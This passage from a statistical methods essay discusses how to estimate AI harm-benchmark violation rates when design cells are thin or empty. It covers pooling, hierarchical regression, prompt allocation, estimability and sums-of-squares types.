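The interval for a cell with 3 violations in 10 narrows to between 3% and 24%. For a cell with no violations in 10, the one-sided upper limit falls from 26% to 8.4%. All of this extra precision comes from the group, so it is only as reliable as the choice of group.

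Pooling is reasonable if the analyst has no reason, before seeing the results, to expect any particular cell to be better or worse than the others in the group. Malicious users usually draw more violations than typical users, so pooling both personas toward one average would make the malicious cells look too safe. Pooling within each persona avoids this.

A cell can also be unusually dangerous for a reason nobody foresaw. Under Beta(1, 24), only about one cell in 5,000 has a true rate above 30%. If a cell's true rate is 30%, its pooled rate from 10 prompts is typically off by 19 points, compared with 14.5 points for its own rate. For an ordinary cell with a true rate of 4%, pooling reduces the typical error from 6.2 points to 1.8. Pooling therefore improves the estimates for most cells but worsens them for the most dangerous ones, which makes it a poor choice if the benchmark is meant to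 find dangerous cells.

The same calculation can still show that a cell may have a high violation rate if the analyst looks beyond the pooled rate. Under the Beta(1, 24) prior, a cell has an 8% chance of a true rate above 10%. After 3 violations in 10, that chance rises to 55%. A report should include this probability and the raw count beside the pooled rate, because 11.4% alone doesn't show how surprising the result was.

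### A regression over all the cells

A cell has several kinds of relatives. French slang prompts about hate resemble other hate prompts, other French prompts and other slang prompts. A hierarchical logistic regression pools in all these directions at once:

log[r / (1 − r)] = baseline + hazard + persona + style + language + interactions + source

The left side is the log odds of a violation. Each term on the right is a number added for the prompt's hazard, persona and so on. The interactions include a number for each pair of levels, such as slang with French, and the source term is shared by prompts from the same fragment or base request.

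The regression pools by treating the numbers for each term as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, whose standard deviation, or spread, it estimates from the data. If hazards hardly change the persona gap, the spread for hazard-persona interactions will be small, and the regression will pull those interactions close to zero. It is hard to estimate a spread from only three levels, so for a factor like persona it is usually better to estimate the main effects without pooling.

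For the hypothetical benchmark with 1,800 cells, this model has 30 main effects and 311 pairwise interactions. None of these terms can represent a danger that appears only in one specific combination of all four factors, so a careful analyst also adds a term for each cell and gives these cell terms their own spread.

Suppose the baseline rate is 4%, slang adds 0.5 to the log odds and French adds 0.3. Without an interaction, the rate for French slang is 8.5%. If slang is especially effective in French and the interaction adds another 0.8, the true rate is 17%. With only 10 French slang prompts, the regression's estimate will be nearer 8.5% unless other interactions are also large.

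A thin cell can differ more from its prediction when the cell term has a larger spread. In the next example, the other terms predict 4%.

| Spread of the cell term (log odds) | Estimate after 0 in 10 | Estimate after 3 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| 0.5 | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 15% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 25% |

With a spread of 0.1, three violations in 10 barely change the estimate. Analysts should therefore publish the fitted spreads and try different assumptions about them. They should also check the source term, which assumes the same correlation in every cluster. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) suggests comparing the regression's uncertainty with clustered standard errors, since a disagreement can reveal that some clusters are much more repetitive than others. In v0.5, the fragments that the team multiplied by substituting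 group names could easily produce such repetitive clusters.

### What the two institutes tested

Two government bodies have promoted regressions of this kind for AI testing. In its February 2026 report AI 800-3, NIST fitted them to results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. *New Report*, NIST's official summary, says that well-specified regressions gave similar average scores to simpler methods but narrower intervals for accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The regressions require more assumptions, some of which the analyst can check. NIST recommends that evaluators use an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions, and calls this type of regression one promising approach.

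*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the UK AI Security Institute's version, a method and software package. The paper says that it gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, and illustrates it with three examples.

In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated accuracies of 47% and 84%. The plain average over all the answers is about 78%. The regression's overall figure is roughly two thirds, midway between the two domains, and Luettgau and colleagues say that the plain average overestimates performance. But the plain average is a raw score over all the answers, and the regression's figure is close to an equal-weight mean of the two domains, so they estimate different quantities. An analyst could get nearly the same result as the regression by averaging the two domain scores.

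The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 questions. The regression and ordinary t-tests showed the same two clear differences. Pooling had little effect because there were so many questions.

The third uses GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with 10 runs per task and 11,650 results in total. Most tasks had success rates near 0% or 100%. A beta-binomial regression predicted the data better than a binomial one, and Luettgau and colleagues recommend it for agent tests. Harm prompts may produce a similar pattern if a model reliably refuses most of them and reliably answers a few.

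None of these examples compares an estimate from a thin cell with a known true rate. An analyst can run that test by taking a large cell, hiding all but 10 of its prompts, fitting the regression and comparing the estimate with the rate across all the cell's prompts.

The package's example settings also need care when there are few prompts. In the first example, Luettgau and colleagues assume beforehand that the spread between domains is probably below 0.2 in log odds, but the coding and reasoning scores differ by about 1.8. The example had thousands of answers, which were enough to override the assumption, but 10 prompts would not be enough.

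### When a model has no violations

Ordinary logistic regression, without pooling, cannot produce a finite estimate for a group with no violations. The log odds of a zero rate are minus infinity, so the fit keeps improving as the group's estimate falls. Statisticians call this separation. Some software reports a large negative estimate with a very large standard error instead of an error message.

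In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models use software tools to carry out unethical workplace requests. They crossed 108 scenarios with five languages, six kinds of social pressure and two system prompts, for 6,480 trials per model. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 took no harmful actions in any trial. The regression had a separate term for each model, so they had to leave these three out and fit it to 174,928 results from the other 27 models.

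In that regression, the odds of harmful action were 11.5 times as high (95% interval 6.5 to 20.1) with a neutral system prompt as with one that tells the model to refuse unethical requests. This estimate describes models that sometimes fail. Dropping the three models that never failed does little harm to an odds ratio, but it would raise the panel's average violation rate by about 11%. Bonás and colleagues avoid that problem by calculating their overall rates from all 30 models.

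Zero violations in 6,480 trials is also weaker evidence than it looks. The upper limit on the violation rate is 0.05% if all the trials are independent, but 2.7% if only the 108 scenarios are.

Separation is much more common in thin cells. A model with a true violation rate of 4% has a 66% chance of no violations on 10 prompts, so a regression with a separate, unpooled term for each cell would fail to produce a finite estimate in about two thirds of such cells. Partial pooling keeps the estimates finite, so the safest models and cells can stay in the analysis, but the assumed spread largely determines how low their estimates can go.

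### Where to add prompts

Better statistics can't do much for a cell with 10 prompts, so at some point the builder has to write more. The simplest rule is to give every cell the same number. A second rule, Neyman allocation, gives the most precise weighted score for a fixed budget if prompts are independent and cost the same:

prompts in cell c ∝ w(c) × √(r(c) × [1 − r(c)])

Here w(c) is the cell's target weight and r(c) is its expected violation rate. Cells with higher target weights or more variable results get more prompts. A third rule gives every cell a minimum number of prompts and distributes the rest by Neyman allocation.

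Suppose a builder can use at most 600 independent prompts for one hazard. The expected violation rates are 1% for typical users, 10% for malicious users and 5% for vulnerable users, and their shares of use are 90%, 9% and 1%. All these figures are invented. The last three columns show the standard error, in percentage points, of three quantities the builder might want to estimate.

| Rule | Typical / malicious / vulnerable prompts | Use-weighted score | Equal-persona score | Vulnerable minus typical |
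|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 200 / 200 / 200 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 1.7 |
| Neyman, use weights | 453 / 136 / 11 | 0.48 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| Neyman, equal weights | 97 / 291 / 212 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.8 |
| At least 59 per cell, then Neyman with use weights | 416 / 125 / 59 | 0.50 | 1.3 | 2.9 |

Each of the first three rules is the best for one of the columns. Neyman allocation with use weights is excellent for estimating how often users will see violations, but it leaves only 11 prompts for vulnerable users. Zero violations on those 11 would still be compatible with a true rate as high as 24%. The minimum of 59 prompts lowers that limit to 5% and adds only about 0.02 points to the standard error of the use-weighted score. This seems the best choice unless the builder cares about just one number.

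The expected rates can come from a small pilot or from pooled estimates. Raw pilot rates are risky because a cell with no violations in the pilot would get no more prompts. Rough guesses are usually good enough. If the builder in the example had assumed the same rate in every cell, the allocation would have been 540, 54 and 6 prompts, and the standard error of the use-weighted score would have been 0.54 instead of 0.48.

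Setting a minimum number of prompts per cell is practical only for fairly broad cells. If a cell produces no failures, it takes 299 prompts to bring the upper limit on its failure rate down to 1%. With that minimum, the 36 combinations of 12 hazards and 3 personas need 10,764 prompts, and all 1,800 cells of the full design need more than half a million.

When prompts come from templates, the builder should spend the budget on new sources first. At a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, doubling the hate prompts from malicious users in v0.5 to 53,060 by adding group names would raise their effective number by about 7. Adding 1,330 prompts from 65 new fragments would raise it by about 450. If a new fragment costs c times as much as another prompt from an old one, the most efficient number of prompts per fragment is √(c × (1 − ρ) / ρ). For c = 10 and ρ = 0.1, this is between 9 and 10, far below the 408 in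 the v0.5 hate cell.

Repeated runs are limited in a similar way. In *Who Gets Named*, unlimited answers to the same 120 prompts would give at most as much information as 465 independent answers. NIST shows how to judge whether repeats are worthwhile by using a regression to separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The AI models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about tables and one about logical arguments. Performance varied more from question to question on the tables, while repeated answers to the same question were less consistent on the logical arguments. Extra runs would therefore help more on the logical arguments. For the tables, writing new questions would help more than repeating the existing ones.

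A builder can also work in two stages, first running a minimum number of prompts in every cell and then adding more where the first results leave an important question open. The cell with 3 violations in 10 is an obvious candidate, since the chance that its true violation rate is above 10% is close to even. But cells chosen for their bad results will usually have lower violation rates when tested again. If Beta(1, 24) describes the group well, the builder should expect about 11 violations in the next 100 prompts, not the 30 that the cell's observed rate would suggest.

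## What can be estimated when cells are empty

Only new prompts can show how a model behaves in an empty cell, but analysts often have to report results before those prompts exist. Comparisons that don't need the missing cell are still possible, but the rest require an assumption about how the factors combine.

Here is the invented table without an interaction, with one cell removed.

| Hazard | Typical user | Malicious user |
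|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 12% |
| Privacy | 6% | empty |

The equal-weight privacy score is the mean of 6% and an unknown rate. If hazard and persona can interact, the three filled cells put no limit on that rate. Two models with identical results in the filled cells would score 4% and 11% on privacy if their rates in the missing cell were 2% and 16%.

Now assume that the effects add, so a malicious user raises the violation rate by the same number of points for both hazards. The rise is 10 points for hate, so the missing rate must be 16% and the privacy score 11%. The analyst can write this score as a combination of filled cells:

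privacy score = r(privacy, typical) + ½ × [r(hate, malicious) − r(hate, typical)] = 6% + 5% = 11%

According to SAS's *The Four Types of Estimable Functions* (2011), a quantity is estimable if some weighted combination of the observations has that quantity as its expected value. For a benchmark, the same weighted combination of filled cells must have the correct expected value for every set of true rates that the model allows. A quantity is not estimable if two allowed sets have the same rates in every filled cell but give different values for that quantity.

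An estimable score can still be wrong. In the invented table with an interaction, the same formula gives a privacy score of 3%, but the true score is 11%. The estimates also depend on the scale. If effects add in log odds instead of percentage points, the missing rate in the table above is 30% and the privacy score is 18%.

If we make no assumption about how the factors combine, we can estimate an average or a difference only if every cell with a nonzero weight contains data.

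### Checking that the table is connected

In a table with two factors, such as hazard and persona, a drawing shows whether an additive model can estimate every cell, including the empty ones. The analyst draws a point for each hazard and each persona, then a line between each hazard and persona whose cell is filled. If the lines connect all the points, the table is called connected, and the additive model gives a unique estimate for every cell.

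The v0.5 table has 10 points and 14 lines. The typical user has a line to all seven hazards, which joins everything. Vulnerable and malicious users share no hazard, but a path runs from one to the other through suicide and self-harm, the typical user and hate. Adding and subtracting the cell rates along that path gives the difference between the two personas:

vulnerable − malicious = r(self-harm, vulnerable) − r(self-harm, typical) + r(hate, typical) − r(hate, malicious)

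Each hazard appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so its effect cancels. The typical user cancels in the same way.

Without the typical user, the drawing splits into two unconnected pieces. Malicious users connect to six hazards, while vulnerable users connect only to suicide and self-harm. If that cell had a high violation rate, nobody could tell whether the hazard or the persona was responsible, even if their effects are additive. AILuminate dropped the typical user, but its table is connected because it includes both of its personas in every hazard (Ghosh et al.).

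A connected table may still give imprecise estimates. The v0.5 table would be connected even with a single typical-user prompt per hazard.

An additive model for v0.5 has nine parameters: a baseline, six differences between hazards and two between personas. With 14 filled cells, five comparisons remain for testing the model's assumption that hazard and persona do not interact. A full table of 21 cells would leave 12, and each of the seven empty cells removes one.

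The six hazards that have both malicious and typical users give five independent comparisons of the gap between those users. The additive assumption looks reasonable if the gap is about 3 points for every hazard, but it is wrong if the gap is 1 point for weapons and 8 for hate.

None of the five involves vulnerable users, who appear in only one filled cell. An additive model can always match that cell exactly by adjusting the vulnerable-user effect. Suppose the violation rates for suicide and self-harm are 0.5% for typical users and 5% for vulnerable ones. The model's estimate would be that vulnerability adds 4.5 percentage points for every hazard, and no result in the file could show that estimate to be wrong.

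The five comparisons also exclude suicide and self-harm, because that hazard has no malicious users. A steady gap across the other six hazards is therefore only indirect evidence about malicious users who ask about self-harm.

With three or more factors, drawings of each pair of factors can be misleading. This four-cell design has the same pattern as an example in the SAS manual.

| Hazard | Persona | Language |
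|---|---|---|
| Hate | Malicious | English |
| Hate | Typical | French |
| Privacy | Typical | Hindi |
| Privacy | Malicious | French |

The difference between hate and privacy cannot be estimated, even if all effects are additive and the drawings for hazard and persona, hazard and language, and persona and language are all connected. Raising the effects of hate and Hindi by 1 point and lowering those of typical users and English by 1 point changes this difference but leaves all four cell rates the same.

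With any number of factors, the analyst can check whether a comparison is estimable by using the regression's design matrix, which has a row for each filled cell and a column for each parameter. The analyst adds the comparison's coefficients as an extra row. The comparison is estimable if this row is a linear combination of the existing rows, in which case adding it doesn't raise the matrix's rank.

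### Four tests with the same label

Many analysts leave these questions to software. A standard analysis of variance table has one row for each factor, with a p-value. The hypothesis tested in a row labeled "hazard" depends on a setting called the type of sum of squares. A sum of squares measures how much a factor improves the model's fit, and the four types differ in which other terms the model includes and how they weight the cells.

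The following table uses the invented rates with an interaction and adds invented prompt counts.

| Hazard | Typical user | Malicious user |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 6% of 3,000 | 8% of 3,000 |
| Privacy | 2% of 3,000 | 20% of 600 |

As before, privacy is 4 points better than hate for typical users and 12 points worse for malicious users.

| Type | Hypothesis about the cell rates | Privacy minus hate |
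|---|---|---|
| I, with hazard entered first | The raw scores are equal | −2 points |
| II | The differences for each persona average zero, using weights set by the prompt counts | 0 points |
| III | The equal-weight means are equal | 4 points |
| IV | The same as Type III when every cell is filled | 4 points |

With this many prompts, the Type I and Type III differences are both statistically significant but in opposite directions, and there is no Type II difference.

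Type I adjusts each factor only for those entered before it, so its results depend on the order. If persona is entered first, the hazard row is the same as for Type II. For two hazards, the Type II weight on each persona is proportional to n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the persona's prompt counts for the two hazards. In this example, the weights are 75% for typical users and 25% for malicious ones.

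Smith and Cribbie (2017), in *Factorial ANOVA with unbalanced data*, recommend Type II for main effects because it tests a meaningful hypothesis with the most statistical power when there is no interaction. *Sums of Squares*, a help page for TIBCO's statistical software, favours Type III on the grounds that researchers want it in 99% of applications, though it describes this figure as a guess. In a harm benchmark, interactions are likely and prompt counts often reflect how the builders used templates, so Type II weights are hard to defend. Type III is better if equal weights are the stated target.

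These are tests on average rates. Logistic regression has similar options, but they compare log odds.

### How an empty cell changes the hypothesis

If one cell of the two-by-two table is empty, the software still prints a row for hazard, but the hypothesis tested in that row depends on which cell is missing. This is true of both Type III and Type IV sums of squares.

| Empty cell | What the hazard row compares | Privacy minus hate |
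|---|---|---|
| None | Both personas, weighted equally | 4 points |
| Privacy, malicious | Typical users only | −4 points |
| Privacy, typical | Malicious users only | 12 points |

Each comparison is legitimate, but they all have the same label, and other analysts might not choose any of them. Williams (1981), in *Missing Cells in a Two-Way Classification*, considered several plausible hypotheses for a table with one missing cell and found that those of likely interest matched an analysis with unadjusted main effects. With the privacy cell for malicious users empty, comparing raw scores this way would make privacy 5 points better than hate, which brings back the problem of unequal persona mixes.

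Larger tables can produce stranger results. In the next invented example, each hazard lacks a different persona.

| Hazard | Typical user | Malicious user | Vulnerable user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | empty | 8% | 3% |
| Privacy | 2% | empty | 9% |
| Scams | 2% | 8% | empty |

For this pattern, Type IV compares each hazard with the last one in the list, using the persona they share. In an alphabetical list, scams come last. Hate and scams have the same rate for malicious users, and privacy and scams have the same rate for typical users, so Type IV finds no difference between hazards. If the builder renames "scams" to "fraud", privacy comes last. Type IV then compares hate with privacy among vulnerable users and finds a gap of 6 points, although no response has changed.

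SAS's manual warns that Type IV hypotheses may not be unique when cells are missing. TIBCO's *GLM Hypothesis Testing* advises against using them to test main effects in such designs, even though SAS developed them for that purpose.

Type III doesn't depend on the order of the list, but it is harder to interpret. For the same pattern of gaps, the coefficients in the SAS manual give:

hate − scams = ⅔ × (direct difference) + ⅓ × (difference via privacy)

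The direct difference between hate and scams is zero, because malicious users get 8% for both. The indirect estimate goes through privacy, adding the hate–privacy difference for vulnerable users (−6 points) to the privacy–scams difference for typical users (0 points). Type III takes a weighted average of the two estimates, which puts hate 2 points better than scams, although the only persona with prompts for both hazards shows no difference. Averaging is sensible if the effects of persona and hazard add, because both estimates then have the same expected value. If the effects interact, the average doesn't describe any group of users that anyone would choose to study.

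### The dispute over Type III

LaMotte (2024), in *Essential Properties of Type III* Methods*, traces Type III to SAS's 1976 release. Before then, researchers had no agreed way to test main effects in unbalanced tables. In 1973, four programs gave different results for the same data, and none clearly defined the effects it tested. Goodnight, who introduced Type III for SAS, argued that its great advantage was that its hypotheses did not depend on cell counts. In the example with four filled cells, writing another 2,400 privacy prompts for malicious users would change the Type I and Type II hypotheses but not the Type III one.

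LaMotte quotes Milliken and Johnson (1984) as calling the Type III hypotheses "the worst hypotheses to consider" when cells are empty, because they saw no reasonable way to interpret them. The comparison of hate with scams illustrates their objection well.

In a 1998 conference talk, the statistician Venables was also dismayed that another statistics program, S-PLUS, had added Type III as a routine option. This objection applies even to full tables. If the effect of a hazard changes with persona, there is no single hazard effect to test, and a routine p-value makes it easier for analysts to overlook the interaction. In a mailing-list discussion, *a kinder view of Type III SS*, Venables (2008) said more calmly that analysts should be clear about both the hypothesis they are testing and the model they are assuming. He also admitted that much of the strong feeling on the subject came from resentment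 of SAS's influence.

McClelland, who started that discussion, replied to such criticism that no type is more valid than another, because each answers a different question. That seems right for full tables. An average over personas can be useful despite an interaction if the analyst has a reason for the weights, such as a known mix of users. But this defence works only if someone states the question, and the default output doesn't include it.

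SAS had defined Type III sums of squares only through instructions and examples, so *A Formula for Type III Sums of Squares* (LaMotte, 2018) gave an explicit formula. The paper also notes that one widely used R package doesn't always reproduce SAS's results. The 2024 paper proves that if a main effect is fully estimable, Type III tests exactly that effect, whatever the cell counts. If only part of the effect is estimable, Type III tests that part and usually other comparisons too. These extra comparisons, which LaMotte calls "lagniappe" (a Louisiana word for a small bonus), depend on the pattern of empty cells.

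Goodnight was right about cell counts, and Milliken and Johnson were right that empty cells change the hypothesis. In a three-by-three table with an empty diagonal, like the one with scams, the six filled cells allow five independent comparisons. Only one, an interaction, is a standard effect. An analyst who tested only standard effects would ignore the other four, while Type III covers all five. LaMotte (2024) is more forgiving of these extra comparisons, finding them not "particularly unreasonable", but shows that each one is half main effect and half interaction.

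This is a reasonable defence of Type III for exploring data. It is weaker for a published claim that a model handles one hazard better than another, because readers will assume the "hazard effect" compares hazards over the same mix of users.

The pattern of gaps in v0.5 is easier to handle. Applying the Type III rules gives a hazard row that compares six hazards using equal shares of typical and malicious users, and compares suicide and self-harm with those six using typical users alone. Both comparisons make sense, but reporting a single p-value for both would hide the fact that they are based on different users.

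### Naming the comparison first

It is better to write the comparison in terms of cells, check that it is estimable, and only then test it. Vidgen and colleagues' v0.5 benchmark has enough cells for some comparisons without assuming that effects add.

| Comparison in v0.5 | Estimable if effects can interact? | Estimable if effects add? |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious minus typical, averaged over the six hazards with both | Yes | Yes |
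| Malicious minus typical, averaged over all seven hazards | No | Yes |
| Vulnerable minus typical, for suicide and self-harm | Yes | Yes |
| Vulnerable minus malicious, for suicide and self-harm | No | Yes |
| Hate minus suicide and self-harm, for typical users | Yes | Yes |
| Hate minus suicide and self-harm, for equal shares of typical and malicious users | No | Yes |

For a comparison with "No" in the middle column, the analyst can narrow the question or state the additive assumption next to the result. Narrowing is usually safer because it needs no assumption about the missing cell. The claim "Malicious users drew more violations in six hazards" is almost as useful as the same claim about seven.

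LaMotte (2017) similarly advises anyone set on testing main effects to test the estimable part and say that the test has no power to detect the rest. TIBCO describes a method by Hocking that follows the same philosophy and tests as much of the original hypothesis as the filled cells allow. That may be none of it, but the reasoning is that admitting a hypothesis is untestable is better than testing a distorted version of it.

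Software can help with the arithmetic, but the analyst has to choose which question to answer. O'Reilly's *Empty Cells*, an extract from a SAS textbook, says that no packaged program has a single best solution for every table with missing cells.

### Leaving cells empty on purpose

A builder can also leave cells empty on purpose. A fractional factorial design uses a chosen subset of the combinations to save money, and the builder accepts in advance that some effects can't be separated. The invented four-cell example in the audit section, in which every pairwise table was full, is a half fraction of a two-by-two-by-two design. Here it is with the invented interaction rates, assuming that language makes no difference.

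| Hazard | Persona | Language | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | Typical | English | 6% |
| Hate | Malicious | French | 8% |
| Privacy | Typical | French | 2% |
| Privacy | Malicious | English | 20% |

The average is 13% in English and 5% in French, so the model looks 8 points worse in English. The whole difference comes from the interaction between hazard and persona. In this design:

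measured English − French = true English − French + ½ × (hazard-persona interaction)

The interaction is 16 points, and half of it appears as a language effect. Statisticians call the two effects confounded, or aliased. The same happens to the other main effects.

| Main effect | Interaction confounded with it |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Persona and language |
| Persona | Hazard and language |
| Language | Hazard and persona |

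Adding prompts to the same four cells would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Testing the other four cells would correct it, because French looks 8 points worse than English in that half, and averaging the two halves gives the true difference of zero.

A half fraction is much safer with more factors. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to a small language model by training 16 of the 32 possible combinations. This design confounds each change's main effect only with the interaction of the other four, and each two-way interaction only with the interaction of the remaining three. Analysts often assume that such high-order interactions are small, but this assumption can't be checked with only these 16 combinations. Sengupta ran every combination twice, which helped measure random variation but couldn't separate the confounded effects.

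Sengupta's results also show the danger of changing one thing at a time, because a change's effect when added alone can be a poor guide to its average effect alongside other changes. One of the five changes, an extra gate in the model's attention layers, reduced the prediction error by 0.019 when added alone to the basic model. Averaged over the 16 combinations, the gate increased the error by 0.0018, which was within the margin for noise.

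*TCARD* (2026) develops designs for prompts that can combine only a limited number of components. It notes that one component may strengthen, weaken or cancel another's effect. The limit leaves some cells empty by design. If no prompt can have more than two components, for example, the interaction of three components can't be estimated.

*Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) crosses two system prompts with four manipulative styles, such as personal insults and conditional approval, each of which is either present or absent. It runs all 32 combinations on each task, so no cells are empty and every interaction between these factors can be estimated.

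SORRY-Bench changes one thing at a time, so it has no prompts in Tamil slang. The following violation rates for two models are invented.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 4% | 4% |
| English slang | 8% | 8% |
| Plain Tamil | 10% | 10% |
| Tamil slang (not in the benchmark) | 14% | 40% |

The two models would get identical results on these parts of SORRY-Bench. The effects of slang and Tamil are additive for Model A, but combining them makes Model B's result 26 points worse than the separate effects suggest.

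The earlier table of four styles and three languages has six filled cells, and an additive model for it has six parameters. The model would therefore fit both sets of results perfectly even if the effects did not add, and no degrees of freedom remain to test for an interaction.

Crossing the factors can also make better use of prompts. If 1,200 prompts are spread evenly over plain English, English slang and plain Tamil, each effect is estimated by comparing 400 prompts with another 400. If the same 1,200 are spread evenly over all four cells, each average effect is estimated by comparing 600 with 600, and the interaction can be estimated too. Rewriting SORRY-Bench's 440 base prompts in Tamil slang would fill the missing cell, which would be enough to tell Model A from Model B.

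## Filling an empty cell or bounding its effect

When a cell with a target weight above zero is empty, the analyst can do one of four things.

| Action | What justifies it | What the published score covers |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the cell out | The gap is structural | The benchmark's full stated scope |
| Narrow the claim | The filled cells answer a useful question | Only the cells that the claim names |
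| Predict the missing rate | Tests on hidden cells show an error small enough for the decision | The full scope, resting partly on a prediction |
| Report bounds | No prediction has passed such a test, or the decision must hold in the worst case | The full scope, as a range |

Leaving a cell out needs no statistical assumption. The six out-of-scope cells for vulnerable users in v0.5 get no weight, so nobody has to guess their rates.

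Most sampling gaps can be handled by narrowing the claim to the cells that have data. Suppose a model's violation rates for suicide and self-harm are 1% for typical users and 6% for vulnerable users, and nobody has written prompts for malicious users. The mean of the two filled cells, 3.5%, is a correct score for "typical and vulnerable users, weighted equally". Reporting 3.5% as the score for all users would assume that the violation rate for malicious users is also 3.5%.

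Narrowing the scope of a published harm score seems the best default. Predicting the empty cell or bounding its effect is for cases where someone needs the full scope, such as a company whose release rule covers malicious users.

### One missing cell, two predictions

The audit found no stated reason why the v0.5 cell for malicious users and self-harm is empty. The following example treats it as a sampling gap, and all its rates are invented.

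| Persona | Suicide and self-harm | Each of the other six hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1% | 0.5% |
| Malicious | empty | 4% |
| Vulnerable | 6% | out of scope |

The v0.5 table is connected, so a model without interactions gives a single answer for the empty cell. But the analyst first has to choose a scale. In percentage points, malicious users add 3.5 points for the other hazards, so the prediction is:

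1% + (4% − 0.5%) = 4.5%

On the log-odds scale, the odds of a violation are 8.29 times as high for malicious users as for typical users. The odds for typical users who ask about self-harm are 0.01 / 0.99 = 0.0101, which gives:

odds = 0.0101 × 8.29 = 0.0838, so the rate is 0.0838 / 1.0838 = 7.7%

With equal weights on the three personas, the category score is (1 + 4.5 + 6) / 3 = 3.8% in the first case and (1 + 7.7 + 6) / 3 = 4.9% in the second. Vulnerable users get the most violations if the missing rate is 4.5%, but malicious users do if it is 7.7%.

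The filled cells don't show which scale is right, because the other six hazards all have the same two rates and both scales fit them perfectly. To tell the scales apart, the analyst needs hazards with different rates for typical users. Both scales would predict 4% if typical users had the same rate for self-harm as for the other hazards. The further apart those typical-user rates are, the more the predictions differ.

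Economists study the same calculation as "difference-in-differences" and call its no-interaction assumption "parallel trends". According to *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020), theory often gives no reason to expect the assumption to hold on one scale rather than another. The paper proves that the choice of scale is harmless only if a similar condition holds for the whole distribution of outcomes, which is often a strong requirement. Its proofs cover transformations of individual outcomes, whereas a benchmark analyst transforms a cell's rate, but the practical advice to justify the scale as carefully as the assumption itself still applies.

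An ordinary confidence interval doesn't include uncertainty about which scale to use. With the v0.5 prompt counts, and assuming independent prompts, the 95% interval for the missing rate is about 3.7% to 5.3% when predicted on the percentage-point scale and 3.5% to 16% on the log-odds scale. The first interval is narrow but excludes the log-odds prediction of 7.7%.

### Bounds without a model

An analyst who trusts neither scale can still bound the category score, because a violation rate must lie between 0% and 100%. The lowest possible score is (1 + 0 + 6) / 3 = 2.3%, and the highest is (1 + 100 + 6) / 3 = 35.7%. These bounds don't account for sampling error in the two filled cells, but they require no assumptions about malicious users.

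Such a wide range can still settle some decisions. If a company requires a score below 2%, the model fails whatever the rate in the missing cell. If the limit is 5%, the model passes only if the missing rate is below 8%. This break-even rate is often more useful to report than the range, because a safety team can discuss whether 8% is plausible.

The width of the score's range equals the missing cell's target weight multiplied by the width of the range for the cell's rate. If the target mix is 90% typical, 9% vulnerable and 1% malicious users, the score lies between 1.4% and 2.4%. Both predictions give 1.5%, because the cell has so little weight that the choice of scale hardly matters.

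Classifying gaps correctly also narrows the bounds. If an overall v0.5 score weighted all 21 cells equally, the seven empty cells would mean it could fall anywhere in a 33-point range. With the six structural gaps excluded, only one of the remaining 15 cells is empty, and the range is under 7 points wide.

Assumptions can narrow the bounds further. A natural assumption is that malicious users elicit at least as many violations as typical users. Vidgen and colleagues found this pattern for most hazards and models, though not all, so the assumption is defensible but could be wrong for a particular model.

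| Assumption about malicious users | Missing rate | Category score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 2.3% to 35.7% |
| At least the typical-user rate | 1% to 100% | 2.7% to 35.7% |
| Above typical users by 0 to 7 points | 1% to 8% | 2.7% to 5.0% |
| Between typical and vulnerable users | 1% to 6% | 2.7% to 4.3% |

The ordering assumption raises the lower bound by a third of a point and doesn't change the upper bound. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the upper bound, so only an assumption about how bad the missing cell could be will narrow the range much.

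The third row assumes that the gap between malicious and typical users is between zero and twice the 3.5 points seen for the other hazards, a compromise between trusting a prediction and assuming nothing. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) reviews similar methods, which let the parallel-trends assumption fail by a limited amount and show how the conclusion changes. The analyst must judge where to set the limit, but can base it on how much the gap varies among hazards with filled cells, and readers can see how a larger limit would change the result.

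The last row has the narrowest range, but its assumption has the weakest support. No v0.5 hazard has prompts from both malicious and vulnerable users, so the benchmark contains no direct evidence about which group's prompts lead to more violations. The log-odds prediction of 7.7% also contradicts the assumption.

Adding a small number of new prompts tightens the bound on the category score more than most of these assumptions do. If a builder wrote 30 independent prompts for the missing cell and the model gave violating responses to two of them, the one-sided 95% upper limit for the cell would be about 20%. The upper bound on the category score would fall from 35.7% to about 9%. Distinguishing a true rate of 4.5% from one of 7.7% would take around 380 prompts.

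### Predictions from larger models

The hierarchical regression used for thin cells can also predict a value for an empty cell. The central prediction is close to the 7.7% above because there are no responses to move the cell's interaction terms away from zero.

The regression also gives a range for the missing rate, which depends on the spread allowed for individual cells around the sum of the other terms. The next table shows 95% ranges for three values of that spread, ignoring uncertainty in the other terms.

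| Spread of the cell term (log odds) | Missing rate | Category score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.4% to 9.2% | 4.5% to 5.4% |
| 0.5 | 3.0% to 18% | 3.3% to 8.4% |
| 1 | 1.2% to 37% | 2.7% to 15% |

An empty cell, unlike a thin one, has no responses to correct a poor prediction. The range therefore depends entirely on the spread, which the analyst has to estimate from other cells or assume.

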